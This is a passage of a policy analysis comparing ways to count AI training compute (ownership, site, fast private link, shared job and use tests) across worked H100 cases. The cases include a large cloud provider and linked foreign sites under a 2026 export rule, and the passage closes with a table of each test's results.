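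The ownership test can also miss a developer's total compute. Suppose the developer rents from two special-purpose companies that have different majority investors, and each company has 60,000 chips at its own site. Each company has 5.93 × 10^19 FLOP/s, so no owner reaches the threshold, but the developer uses a total of 1.19 × 10^20 FLOP/s.

The ownership test can also group chips that no one uses together. An investment firm might control three special-purpose companies that each rent 40,000 chips to a different developer. The test counts all 120,000 chips as the firm's, but the firm doesn't decide what runs on them, and no developer has more than 40,000.

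An undercount of this kind might show up in the developer's accounts. A company's balance sheet does not usually include the assets of a business in which the company holds 20%, so the chips could be missing, but the accounts should still disclose large lease commitments. The authority could ask what the developer was renting and read the lease to see whether the developer had exclusive use of the chips and decided what they ran. Purchase records would show who owned the chips.

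The shareholder agreement matters mainly under an ownership test, because its terms might make the developer the owner in substance, by the reasoning in Canon's case. The draft doesn't need that argument, since a right to use the chips is enough.

### Case 5: a large cloud with no large customer

A cloud company has 200,000 H100s, divided equally among sites in eight regions. It rents them to many unrelated customers, none of which uses more than 2,000.

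200,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 = 1.98 × 10^20 FLOP/s in total

25,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 = 2.47 × 10^19 FLOP/s per region

2,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 = 1.98 × 10^18 FLOP/s for the largest customer

The ownership test puts the company at almost twice the threshold. So does the looser functional-link test if fast private links join the regions, as they usually do at large cloud companies. The largest customer has compute equal to only 2% of the threshold and would need about four years at 40% utilisation to perform 10^26 operations. A duty to test frontier models would have little purpose unless the cloud company trained models of its own.

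For duties of this kind, the draft counts rented chips toward the customers' totals, so the company would have to rent out about 99,000 of its 200,000 chips to get below the threshold. If demand fell and it could rent out only 80,000, the 120,000 idle chips would put it above the threshold. That seems right, because it could use them for its own training run.

If the authority had counted too much compute, its register would list a frontier-scale operator whose records showed no job on more than 2,000 chips. Billing records can establish this if they identify customers correctly, but a record that no customer uses more than 2,000 chips might mean only that no account does. One developer with 51 accounts of 2,000 chips each would have 102,000 chips, enough to pass the threshold.

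A provider that reported by account would report none of those 51, because each is far below the draft's reporting tier of about 10,100 chips. The draft requires providers to group accounts by ultimate parent, so six of them would be enough to trigger a report.

### Case 6: 900 chips under the 2026 export rule

The export rule caps covered companies' access at 12,000,000 TPP. Suppose three linked sites in one foreign country each let the same Chinese company use 300 H100s.

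300 × 15,832 = 4,749,600 TPP per site

3 × 4,749,600 = 14,248,800 TPP together

Each site alone is at about 40% of the limit, but the rule adds linked sites together, so the company's total access exceeds the limit. An operator that checked each site separately would undercount that access. The sites might also use too little electricity to attract attention. According to National Law Review, BIS guidance from May 2025 directed exporters' attention to data centres above 10 megawatts, whereas 300 H100s need roughly 0.4 megawatts. Network and scheduling records would show whether the sites share resources and therefore count as linked.

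Next, suppose the operator divides the same 900 chips equally between two unrelated Chinese companies.

450 × 15,832 = 7,124,400 TPP for each company

If the limit applies to each company separately, both are well below it. If it applies to all covered customers together, the total is still about 14.2 million and a supplier needs a licence. The chips, the sites and the amount of compute going to Chinese companies are the same under either reading.

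The rule does not make clear which reading is right, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes. The law firm Wiley Rein paraphrases the limit in the singular, as compute provided to "an entity", but does not argue for that reading. Plural wording would not settle the question either, since a limit on access for "companies" could apply to each company separately or to all of them together.

An operator that counted the companies separately could later learn, perhaps from a BIS investigation, that it had exceeded the limit by more than 2 million TPP. An operator that combined them unnecessarily would have to seek a licence or take back 143 of the 900 chips, about 16% of the rental, to get down to 757. Giving up that share may be worthwhile until BIS clarifies the rule.

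Some facts would make the choice between readings irrelevant. If contracts showed that one company was using its 450 chips to train a model for the other, the second company would have the benefit of all 900, because the rule also covers compute provided "for" a company. Ownership records showing a common parent would strengthen the case for combining the two companies' chips, although the rule does not clearly give a corporate group a single limit. If the companies are independent, the remaining question is one of law, and further evidence about them will not help answer it.

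The older BIS control, which depends on whether one entity from a listed country uses more than half of a data centre, could give a different result. If each site had 500 H100s, a single Chinese company using 300 at one site would meet that test with 60%, but two companies using 150 each would not meet it because each would use only 30%.

### Where the tests disagree

The ownership test gives too low a count for a developer that rents chips from others and too high a count for an owner that rents its chips out. It is still the natural test for a duty to report where chips are, because the 200,000-chip cloud in case 5 would go unreported under the use test alone.

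The site test undercounts compute in cases 1, 3 and 6. Its figure in case 5 is low only because the cloud company's chips are spread across sites. If all 200,000 were on one campus, the test would count them as a single cluster of 1.98 × 10^20 FLOP/s, even though the largest customer would still have only 2,000 chips.

A test based on fast private links counts too much compute when connected sites do separate work, and too little when a low-communication method makes such links unnecessary. Requiring a shared job corrects both errors, but the authority can apply that test only after the job has started and the authority has learned of it. The use test is the most accurate one available before training starts. It goes wrong mainly when a company can use chips that it does not combine, as with the regional chatbots and the move between clouds.

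When the authority overcounts compute, the operator usually has to file a report and produce its logs. Undercounting could let a developer with 120,000 H100s finish a frontier-scale run in under a month, probably before the authority corrected its figure. It therefore makes sense to start from the higher total, and lower it when the operator provides evidence, if the threshold leads only to reporting and testing duties. The argument is weaker for a rule like the export control, under which a high count can stop a sale.

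The table shows the largest number of H100s that each test adds together for the developer, operator or customer in question. Case 4 assumes the special-purpose company owns the chips. It takes about 101,000 chips to reach the threshold in cases 1 to 5, and 758 to exceed the limit in case 6.

| Case | Ownership | Site | Fast private link | Shared job | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. One model on four owned sites | 120,000 (above) | 30,000 (below) | 120,000 (above) | 120,000 (above) | 120,000 (above) |
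| 2. Same sites, four tenants | 120,000 (above) | 30,000 (below) | 120,000 (above) | 30,000 (below) | 30,000 (below) |
| 2. Same sites, owner's regional chatbots | 120,000 (above) | 30,000 (below) | 120,000 (above) | 30,000 (below) | 120,000 (above) |
| 3. One model on three rented clouds | 0 (below) | 40,000 (below) | 40,000 (below) | 120,000 (above) | 120,000 (above) |
| 4. Sole tenant with a 20% stake | 0 (below) | 120,000 (above) | 120,000 (above) | 120,000 (above) | 120,000 (above) |
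| 5. Cloud with many small customers | 200,000 (above) | 25,000 (below) | 200,000 (above) | 2,000 (below) | 2,000 (below) |
| 6. One covered company, three linked sites | 0 (below) | 300 (below) | 900 (above) | Depends on the job | 900 (above) |
| 6. Two covered companies, same sites | 0 (below) | 150 each or 300 combined (below) | 450 each (below) or 900 combined (above) | Depends on the job | 450 each (below) or 900 combined (above) |
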